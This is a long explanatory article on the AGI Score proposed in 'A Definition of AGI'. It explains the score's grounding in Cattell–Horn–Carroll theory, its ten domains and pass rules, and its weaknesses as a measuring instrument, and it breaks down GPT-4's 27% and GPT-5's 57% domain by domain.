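# The AGI Score: rating GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% against a well-educated adult

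## Why the authors wanted a measurable definition, and the theory of human abilities they used

The AGI Score is the percentage of a well-educated adult's mental range that an AI system covers. Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". A system at 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing and can then answer questions, write and converse. Newer language models also handle images and sound.

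The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, announced the definition on October 16, 2025, and the paper appeared on October 21. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* scored GPT-5 at 58%, one point higher than the paper does.

The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that deep learning alone will not produce general intelligence; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the score is based. Their agreement on one measure, despite such different expectations of AI, counts somewhat in its favor but doesn't make it right. McGrew gave the paper expertise in the theory, but his involvement also means that its praise of the theory as "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence"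 comes in part from someone who helped develop it.

### Earlier definitions of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the term "AGI" is a moving goalpost, because the criteria shift each time a specialized system masters something people thought required human intellect, such as mathematics or art. As a result, they say, nobody can tell how far away AGI is. The term's history partly supports them, since people have used it to mean very different things.

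The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They didn't have to be conscious, as long as they could do the job. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud, as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. That definition emphasized learning to solve problems that the system's makers had not foreseen, but like Gubrud's, it didn't include a test.

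OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may be exact enough for a mission statement, but it was too vague for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers a December 2024 report by the news site The Information that the two companies had agreed on a financial test. Under that test, AGI would exist when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

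Hendrycks and colleagues reject a profit target because, although measurable, it measures the wrong thing: the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system would also earn nothing if its makers gave it away. The companies have since moved away from the profit target. In October 2025, the month of the AGI Score, they agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with revenue payments that run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. A day earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, this time without defining AGI.

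In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale called the Levels of AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarize it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An "Emerging" system is on a par with an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this account, the systems of about 2024 were at the "Emerging" level.

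The ladder defines how well a system must perform much more precisely than how broad its abilities must be. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the ladder has only two grades of generality, "narrow" and "general". The imprecision about breadth seems to be the bigger gap for tracking progress. The ladder refers to "most tasks" without listing them, so two evaluators who choose different tasks could put the same model on different rungs.

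People still disagree about how to define AGI. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organization that tests AI models, mentions another economic criterion, growth of 10% in world output. It then adopts its own working definition of AGI as AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on projects that last months. No single well-educated adult could do that, whereas the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues requires only what one capable person can do. Unlike the economic definitions, though, their standard includes abilities that no employer would pay for separately, such as remembering yesterday's conversation or humming along to a beat.

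To make such a standard measurable, the authors needed a list of what an adult mind can do. AI researchers usually test systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but a collection of benchmarks isn't guaranteed to cover every ability. Psychologists who build intelligence tests had faced the same problem in testing people.

### How psychologists infer abilities from test scores

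Their list of human abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Psychologists can't observe abilities directly, but they can compare scores from many people on many tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. Factor analysis works backward from that pattern to a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce it.

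Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, a general-knowledge quiz, number series to continue, and puzzles with a missing piece to find. The correlations between the scores, where 1 means that two tests rank people identically and 0 means that they have no linear relation, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | Knowledge quiz | Number series | Pattern puzzles |
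|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge quiz | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number series | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

The first two tests go together and so do the last two. The links across the pairs are weaker, but they are not zero. Now assume that each score mixes one hidden ability with everything else that affects a result, such as luck on the day:

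score = λ × ability + remainder

All the quantities are on a standard scale, the remainders are unrelated to one another and to the abilities, and λ, the "loading", is the strength of the link between the test and the ability. Under this assumption, two tests of the same ability correlate at the product of their loadings. If every loading is 0.8, that gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For two tests of different abilities, the product is also multiplied by the correlation between the abilities. If that correlation is 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. Two hidden abilities, correlated at 0.5, therefore account for the whole table. The analyst has to name the abilities by looking at the tests, since the arithmetic doesn't identify them. Here the first pair of tests seems to draw on what a person has learned, and the second on working things out afresh.

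Real studies use dozens of tests and find more factors. Those factors also correlate with one another, so an analyst can apply the same method to them and extract a single higher-level factor, called the general factor or *g*. Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904, after finding that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated.

CHC theory has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) or spatial scanning (finding a path through a maze), are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning or visual processing, each group several narrow ones, and *g* is at the top. The method has a limitation that matters for machines, because factor analysis relies on differences between people, and an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree barely shows up in the correlations.

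The theory grew out of two lines of work. Cattell had separated fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person accumulates. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than crystallized knowledge (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*). By 1991, Cattell's student Horn had extended the pair to nine or ten broad abilities. Carroll, meanwhile, reanalyzed data from more than 460 earlier studies and in 1993 published a three-level hierarchy whose middle level looked much like Horn's list.

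The two camps had already met in 1985, at a meeting about revising the Woodcock–Johnson test battery, and over the next two decades researchers including McGrew combined the two models. But Horn denied for the rest of his life that a general factor exists, while Carroll thought the evidence for it was overwhelming. Other psychologists dispute more of the theory than the general factor.

Test publishers use the theory to design intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests moved toward CHC designs in the late 1990s and 2000s. A typical battery has tests for several of the broad abilities. The publisher gives these tests to a large sample of people to establish norms, which psychologists use to convert each new raw score into a position among people of the same age. An IQ of 100 is average, and an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation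 above that, higher than about 84% of people.

The AGI Score keeps the inventory of abilities and many of the kinds of task, but it awards points for the abilities a system shows instead of ranking the system against people. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms. They say earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, "lack robust comparisons to human performance".

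### The ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the score equally among ten domains, 10 points each, to favor breadth. The right-hand column pairs each domain with the CHC broad ability it most resembles.

| Domain | What it covers | CHC broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture familiar to most well-educated people | Comprehension-knowledge (crystallized intelligence) |
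| Reading and Writing Ability | Everything from recognizing letters to understanding documents and writing clear prose | Reading and writing |
| Mathematical Ability | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | Quantitative knowledge |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | New problems: deduction, induction, planning, working out what others believe, adapting to an unstated rule | Fluid reasoning |
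| Working Memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in active attention | Short-term memory |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | Learning new things from recent experience and keeping them | Long-term storage and retrieval |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Reaching stored knowledge quickly, without making things up | Long-term storage and retrieval |
| Visual Processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and generating images and video | Visual processing |
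| Auditory Processing | Speech, rhythm and music, including a natural speaking voice | Auditory processing |
| Speed | Doing simple things fast: reading, copying, sums, reacting to a signal | Processing speed, and reaction time |

The authors score working memory and long-term memory storage separately. They treat a language model's context window, the amount of text or other material it can take into account at one time, as working memory. Reading material in the window does not change the model itself, and a new conversation starts with an empty window. Long-term storage would mean that the system retains next week what it learned today, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned a point for it.

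The match with CHC theory is loose in places. Older versions of the theory treat long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but here it is split into two domains worth 20 points in total, while processing speed and reaction time share 10. Visual Processing includes producing a short video, a task found in no IQ battery. Jolakoski and colleagues call the domains "CHC-inspired", which is about right. Social skill has no separate domain. Hendrycks and colleagues place reading facial expressions under Visual Processing and understanding other people's beliefs under On-the-Spot Reasoning. On the project's website they also sort the framework under four headings (acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output), but these don't affect the score.

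### What the authors leave out

The AGI Score gives no points for motor skill or touch. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors", so a robot's clumsy hand should not count against the intelligence that controls it. They chose to leave these abilities out, although McGrew's own extensions of CHC theory include psychomotor and tactile abilities. The exclusion isn't complete, because one entry under Speed covers moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately.

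The definition also excludes economic value. The authors say they are defining human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension on the list, not the combined expertise of all educated people, which would be a superhuman target. The standard is still higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a college degree alone would not be enough to score 100%.

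The examples are in English and lean toward one culture. For instance, General Knowledge has a heading for US history. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that later researchers adapt the tests to other languages. They also define two kinds of dangerous AI separately from the score. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The authors think either could arrive before AGI.

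## How test results become points out of 100

To turn the ten domains into a number, Hendrycks and colleagues divide each one into smaller scored entries, or cells, and attach a pass rule to every cell. The AGI Score is a sum over all the cells:

AGI Score = Σ (w × f)

Here w is the number of points a cell is worth, and f is the share of its pass rule that the system meets, from 0 to 1. The weights of the 47 cells add up to 100. In 22 cells, f can only be 0 or 1. In the other 25, a system earns points in steps of one or two, so a system with three of the four points for induction has f = 3/4. The share f differs from the share of questions a system answers correctly. If the pass mark is 85% and there is no partial credit, a result of 84% gives f = 0.

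| Domain | Cells and their points |
|---|---|
| General Knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 |
| Reading and Writing Ability | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 |
| Mathematical Ability | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 |
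| Working Memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 |
| Visual Processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 |
| Auditory Processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 |
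| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each |

Some weights within a domain reflect how the tests are grouped rather than how important each ability is. Vision gets 4 of the 10 points for working memory because part of text memory already counts under reading and part of sound memory under Auditory Processing. Induction gets 4 because the same kind of puzzle appears in both words and pictures. Tasks worth the same number of points can also differ in difficulty. A system earns one point for moving up from school-level to competition-level algebra, and one for handling a virtual mouse as quickly as an average adult.

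### Four kinds of pass rule

The most exact rules are thresholds on public benchmarks. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score over 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and over 80% on a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. A score over 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, earns the 2 points for arithmetic. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up false statements, a system must have a hallucination rate under 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

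Some of these thresholds come from human results. A system earns 2 points for transcribing clear speech with fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong, and 2 more for staying under 12.69% on harder recordings. The paper labels both figures "human-level". Most of the other thresholds are round numbers such as 80% or 90%, which the paper does not derive from anything. The 80% pass mark on SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, may be too low. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that people average 88.9% on a subset of it. Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors. If the subset is typical, a system could pass while doing worse than an average person.

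For school subjects and writing, the AGI Score uses exams that people take. A system earns a point for a subject by scoring 5, the top grade, on its Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Physics requires a 5 on two exams. According to the paper, a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. For writing, a system earns all 3 points by scoring 4 out of 6 on the essay prompts of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.

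Other rules compare the system directly with people. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. On each of the verbal and visual versions, the system gets no points below the 50th percentile of the human population, 1 point from the 50th and 2 points from the 90th. The 6 points for fluency and the 10 for Speed also depend on human performance. In one fluency task, the system has a minute to list uses for a pencil and must do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. The paper has no table of how adults do on these tasks, so an examiner has to find or estimate the human figures.

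In the remaining cells, an examiner judges example tasks. The appendices suggest tasks such as counting the letter "r" in "raspberry", saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and generating an image of a horse with eight legs. Example tasks with no named test behind them decide 37 of the 100 points, including all of Long-Term Memory Storage, where the questions come in a new session after a delay. Many of the tasks have answers that anyone can check, but others depend on taste, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds "natural and not robotic". Even for the checkable tasks, the paper rarely sets how many a system must get right. One exception is remembering a list of 10 to 20 words, where the system should recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it recalls should have been on the list.

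### Necessary and sufficient tests

The paper labels many of the named tests either "sufficient" or "necessary". Passing a sufficient test earns a system the points, provided that it hasn't memorized the answers. A system that fails might still persuade the examiner with other evidence. A system that fails a necessary test doesn't get the points, and one that passes still has to do well on whatever else the examiner tries.

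Hendrycks and colleagues write that they usually treat datasets as necessary but not sufficient. That describes their rules for vision fairly well. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognizing images, is necessary, with a threshold of 85%. So are the two benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In mathematics they do the opposite, and treat GSM8K and the algebra and geometry parts of a benchmark called MATH as sufficient. The AP exams and the GRE essays are also sufficient. In total, sufficient tests can settle about 20 of the 100 points.

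Arithmetic shows how a sufficient test can be too generous. One of the 2 points for arithmetic is for calculating with numbers of up to five digits, and the other is for solving word problems. Passing GSM8K earns both points, even though it contains only word problems. A system could therefore get full marks without being tested on a calculation such as 60,003 − 46,789.

A few rules have neither label. For example, a score above 55% on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, only "suggests proficiency", and the rule also requires a hallucination rate below 1% on another test. The examiner decides how strong the evidence has to be.

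### Caps and jumps

Some areas of General Knowledge have capped scores. The science cell covers physics, chemistry and biology, but any two of them earn the full 2 points, so a system can get full marks without knowing any physics. Two of the five social sciences and two of the four kinds of history are also enough. A system could therefore fail six of the twelve subjects and still get all 6 points across these three areas. The paper's reason for the caps is that it requires "appreciable knowledge" of each area, not of every subject. This seems fair for a standard based on one educated person, since few adults would get a 5 in both chemistry and art history.

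Visual Processing scores rise in jumps instead. The perception cell covers five tasks: recognizing images, captioning them, spotting what is odd or missing in them, captioning short video clips, and telling whether a video shows something implausible. A system earns 2 points if it can do one to four of these tasks and 4 points if it can do all five. If one system can only recognize images and its successor can do everything except judge implausible videos, the successor is much more useful, but both score 2 for perception.

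The visual reasoning cell is stricter still. To earn any points, a system has to exceed 80% on all five benchmarks, which range from mentally folding shapes to reading clocks. But in image and video generation, each of three tasks is worth 1 point. The paper doesn't explain why it awards credit in smaller steps for generating images than for understanding them.

### On-the-spot reasoning, from results to points

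On-the-Spot Reasoning uses most of these rules, so it makes a good worked example. The paper tests deduction with LogiQA 2.0, a benchmark of logic puzzles. One of the planning tasks is to arrange a trip to three cities when direct flights connect only some of them. For adaptation, the paper uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. The results below are invented, and they assume the examiner finds no other reason to withhold points.

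| Cell | Pass rule | Invented result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (2) | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | 88% | 2 |
| Induction, in words (2) | Average percentile on two sets of Raven's matrices: 1 point from the 50th, 2 from the 90th | 93rd and 89th, average 91st | 2 |
| Induction, in pictures (2) | The same | 58th and 46th, average 52nd | 1 |
| Theory of mind (2) | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 91% and 85% | 0 |
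| Planning (1) | 90% on Natural Plan and 90% on PlanBench BlocksWorld | 92% and 97% | 1 |
| Adaptation (1) | Fewer than 15 errors on the card-sorting test | 17 errors | 0 |

The total is 6 out of 10. The system misses the threshold on the second theory-of-mind benchmark, ToMBench, by 0.4 percentage points, and its good result on the first doesn't make up for that. Four more correct answers per thousand on ToMBench would raise the total to 8. The scoring of the matrices is more lenient, because the authors average the two sets before applying the thresholds. Passing the card-sorting test is sufficient for the last point but not required, so an examiner with other evidence of adaptation could still give it.

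The paper gives GPT-5's points in this domain but hardly any of the results behind them, so a reader has to work backward. GPT-5 got 7 points: full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, 2 of the 4 for induction, and 0 for adaptation. Full marks for theory of mind imply at least 87.5% and 85.4% on the two benchmarks. The 2 points for induction could both be for words, which would put GPT-5 at or above the 90th percentile there, or they could be one for words and one for pictures. The first split fits better with Khoja and Hiscott's report that models do worse than most people on matrices shown as images, while top models do better than most people when given the same puzzles as text.

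GPT-4 got 0 in every reasoning cell, and the paper calls its reasoning "negligible". The points alone don't show that it was negligible, because a system could score at the 49th percentile on both versions of the matrices, 85% on the logic puzzles and 89% on both planning benchmarks, and still get a zero.

### When a fraction of a percent is worth four points

The largest all-or-nothing cell is the one for hallucinations. A system with a hallucination rate of 4.9% on SimpleQA earns 4 points, as much as full marks in algebra and geometry together, while a system with 5.1% earns 0. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark has 4,326 questions, so the gap between the two systems is about nine answers. A system loses all 4 points at its 217th false answer. If the questions are treated as a random sample of all the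 questions one might ask, the standard error of a 5% rate is about a third of a percentage point. That is more than the gap between the two systems, so the difference is not statistically significant.

The answer key also has mistakes. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, and reputable sources disagree on others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A system that never made anything up might therefore still have up to about 3% of its answers marked wrong, more than half of its allowance.

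A bigger problem is that the pass rule doesn't define the hallucination rate. Wei and colleagues don't use the term as a metric. They grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and those grades allow at least two definitions:

rate among all questions = incorrect / (correct + incorrect + not attempted)

rate among attempts = incorrect / (correct + incorrect)

Whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those attempted hardly matters for a model that nearly always answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was wrong on 60.8% of all questions and 62% of those it attempted. The difference is much larger for a model that often declines to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declined about three quarters of the questions and was wrong on 19.6% of all questions but 79.4% of its attempts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists the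 hallucination rate separately from accuracy and explains it only as "how often the model hallucinated". Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate at more than 30% "of questions", which suggests a share of all questions. GPT-5 fails at that level under either definition, but the definition could decide all 4 points for a model near the 5% mark.

On the first definition, a system that answers every question with "I don't know" has a rate of 0% and passes. On the second, a system can still pass by attempting ten questions it is sure about and refusing the rest. Wei and colleagues describe a better kind of score, in which a correct answer counts 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −p. With p = 19, a system scores 0 when it is right on 95% of its attempts, which is equivalent to a 5% rate among attempts. But a system that knows more also scores higher, and one that refuses every question scores 0. A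 pass rule that required a minimum total on this score would reward both knowledge and caution. Currently, an examiner has to notice the evasion and withhold the points.

Thresholds also hide progress that falls short of them. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of keeping track of one's position in a scene. On the SPACE subset, the result rose from 43.8% to 70.8%. These large gains over 15 months added nothing to GPT-5's score, because the thresholds are 90% on a small version of MindCube and 80% on SPACE. A later model could pass the SPACE threshold by gaining about 10 percentage points, far fewer than the 27 GPT-5 gained without credit. The score can therefore stay flat while models improve and then rise by several points at once, so a straight line through two scores is a poor way to predict later ones.

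### Checks for memorized answers

Many test questions and their answers are on the web, so a language model may have learned from them and could pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material that closely resembles the tests. They therefore make most of the sufficient tests "subject to memorization and robustness checks", and they advise examiners to rephrase the questions or replace them with similar ones.

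In a GSM8K problem printed in the paper, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow pens, then buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red ones, for a total of 98 pens. An examiner could rename her and change the numbers to 17, 12, 5 bags of 8 and 3 bags of 7, for a total of 90. Both problems are equally easy for a system that can do arithmetic. If a system solves the original but often fails on such variants, it has probably memorized the benchmark.

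The advice is sound, but the paper doesn't say how many questions to change or how large a drop in score should make a system lose its points. Suppose a system scores 97% on GSM8K and 93% on reworded problems. One examiner might dismiss the drop as noise and pass the system, while another might fail it for scoring below 95% once the wording changed. The paper also reports no results of such checks for GPT-4 or GPT-5.

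Private questions give better protection, and the authors use them for induction. Their two sets of Raven's matrices are unpublished, so nobody else can repeat the measurement on the same puzzles. For the cells that depend on example tasks, the risk of contamination grows over time, because the paper prints many of the examples with their answers and later models may well have been trained on them. Anyone who grades such a model has to write new examples.

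### A specification instead of a dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples, and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They stress that their definition is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". Different people can publish different estimates, and readers can decide whose judgment seems reasonable.

The main benefit is that task descriptions stay useful longer than fixed datasets, which eventually become too easy for models. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA partly because two older sets of factual questions, from 2017 and 2019, had become too easy for the models of 2024. If the AGI Score consisted of a fixed list of datasets, its authors would have to replace them every few years or accept results that no longer showed much. A description such as "find the typos in this document" stays usable because an examiner can always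 bring a new document. Hand grading also covers abilities that are hard to test automatically, such as holding a conversation without awkward delays.

This makes the scores harder to reproduce, first because the system being tested can vary. GPT-5's score comes from its "Auto" mode. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The router's choice depends partly on the wording, so adding "think hard about this" can change which model answers. OpenAI also keeps retraining the router on signals from users, and smaller models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Two people who ask GPT-5 the same question a month apart may therefore get answers from different models.

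The harness, meaning the software that controls a model's tools and memory during a test, can matter even more. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their adaptation cell to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's later model Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the harness of its organizer, the ARC Prize, and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved the model's memory. With almost any pass mark, Astra would fail using the first harness and pass using the second.

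Scores can also depend on who grades the answers. Psychologists who use judgment in scoring usually have two people grade the same answers and report how often they agree. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such check. If two examiners disagreed about a fifth of the 37 points that depend on example tasks alone, and one of them was always more generous, their totals would differ by about 7 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted people to use the score to measure progress over time, but replacing old tests makes this difficult. If someone grades a 2027 model with harder tests than those used in 2025, part of the difference between the scores will come from the tests.

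The trade seems worthwhile for a definition of AGI, which has to outlast the models and benchmarks of the year it was written. It does more harm to a measuring instrument, though examiners could undo much of that harm by publishing their questions, the system's answers, the settings and the dates along with the points. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is too large to be explained by differences in grading, but these differences could easily produce a gap of two or three points between models graded by different people.

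## The points GPT-4 and GPT-5 won and lost

Under these rules, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 more points than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same number in the other three.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and Writing Ability | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematical Ability | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
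| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Working Memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual Processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory Processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** | **43** |

GPT-4 got full marks in 10 of the 47 cells and no marks in 32. GPT-5 got full marks in 21, partial marks in 8, and no marks in 18.

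| Domain | Points in each cell, GPT-4 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| General Knowledge | Common sense 2 → 2, science 2 → 2, social science 2 → 2, history 2 → 2, culture 0 → 1 |
| Reading and Writing Ability | Letters and words 0 → 1, reading 2 → 3, writing 3 → 3, English usage 1 → 3 |
| Mathematical Ability | Arithmetic 2 → 2, algebra 1 → 2, geometry 0 → 2, probability 1 → 2, calculus 0 → 2 |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | Deduction 0 → 2, induction 0 → 2, theory of mind 0 → 2, planning 0 → 1, adaptation 0 → 0 |
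| Working Memory | Text 2 → 2, sound 0 → 0, vision 0 → 1, combinations 0 → 1 |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | All three cells 0 → 0 |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Fluency 4 → 4, avoiding hallucinations 0 → 0 |
| Visual Processing | Perception 0 → 2, generation 0 → 2, reasoning 0 → 0, scanning 0 → 0 |
| Auditory Processing | Speech sounds 0 → 0, speech recognition 0 → 4, voice 0 → 2, rhythm 0 → 0, musical judgment 0 → 0 |
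| Speed | Reading, writing and arithmetic 1 → 1 each, the other seven cells 0 → 0 |

These points represent credit earned on tasks, but are easy to misread as degrees of ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) converts every cell to a percentage, with 100% standing for human-equivalent proficiency, which gives GPT-5 25% for visual working memory and 50% for perception. The 25% means only that GPT-5 earned the point for one of four tasks, and the 50% could mean anything from one to four of five tasks. Neither figure shows that GPT-5 remembers images a quarter as well as a person, or sees half as well.

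### Where the 30 extra points came from

Reasoning and mathematics account for 13 of the 30 points gained, and both gains probably have the same main cause. In 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Khoja and Hiscott give this as their example of a "standard breakthrough", bigger than routine engineering but smaller than a change of paradigm. They write that GPT-4, which came before it, struggled with simple logic puzzles, while GPT-5 approaches human fluency and precision, especially in text. Advanced mathematics requires on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so one advance in reasoning can raise scores in both domains.

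In mathematics, GPT-4 had full marks for arithmetic. It had one of the two points each for algebra and probability, for problems at the level of the SAT, an American college admissions test, but missed the points for competition algebra and undergraduate probability. It had no points for geometry or calculus, not even for introductory exercises such as finding the limit of √(9x⁴ + 1) / (x² − 3x + 5) as x grows without bound. The answer is 3, because for very large x the top is close to 3x² and the bottom is close to x². Zero seems a harsh mark for a model with full marks for writing essays and for three kinds of academic knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues publish no test result to support it. GPT-5 has all 10 points, including those for competition geometry and multivariable calculus.

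The paper attributes GPT-5's 4-point gain in reading and writing to three weaknesses in GPT-4. GPT-4 had a poor grasp of the letters inside words. Language models process text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters long. A model that receives "raspberry" as two or three chunks doesn't receive each letter separately, so it can miscount the r's. GPT-4 also had a small context window, which kept it from reading long documents, and an imprecise working memory, which made it a poor proofreader. It earned two of the three points for reading and one of the three for English usage.

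Khoja and Hiscott name a "much larger context window" among GPT-5's main improvements, but it hardly affects the score. Both models get full marks for working memory in text because the tasks are short, such as adding a number to a list of three and then reversing the list. The longer window helps GPT-5 earn the point for understanding a whole document, and perhaps one for proofreading a document of several pages. Even hundreds of thousands of extra words in the window would add no more points than that. Khoja and Hiscott's list of main improvements also includes images, sound and mathematics, but not reasoning, the domain with the largest gain.

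GPT-5 gained its extra point in General Knowledge for culture, which has one point for current affairs and one for popular culture. The gain was probably in current affairs, because examiners leave web search on for those questions. The popular culture questions are harder for a model that handles images and audio poorly, since they include naming a person in a photograph and supplying the next word of "White Christmas" after hearing the opening.

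### How much of the gain is sight and hearing

The remaining 12 points are for images and sound: 6 in Auditory Processing, 4 in Visual Processing and 2 in Working Memory. GPT-4 earned none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a text-only model from 2023 that "had no ability to perceive or generate images", and they also give it no credit for sound.

New senses therefore account for at least 40% of the gain. The share may be somewhat higher. For example, some geometry problems come with a figure, so GPT-4 may also have lost points in mathematics because it could not process images.

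At least 30 of the 100 points require sight or hearing: 20 in Visual and Auditory Processing, 8 in Working Memory, and 2 for induction puzzles shown as pictures. GPT-4 earned none of these 30 points, and GPT-5 earned 12 or 13, depending on whether one of its induction points was for pictures. Of the other 70 points, GPT-4 earned 27 (39%) and GPT-5 earned 44 or 45 (63% or 64%). Even without any credit for seeing and hearing, the improvement in what the models can do with text is large, at about 25 percentage points.

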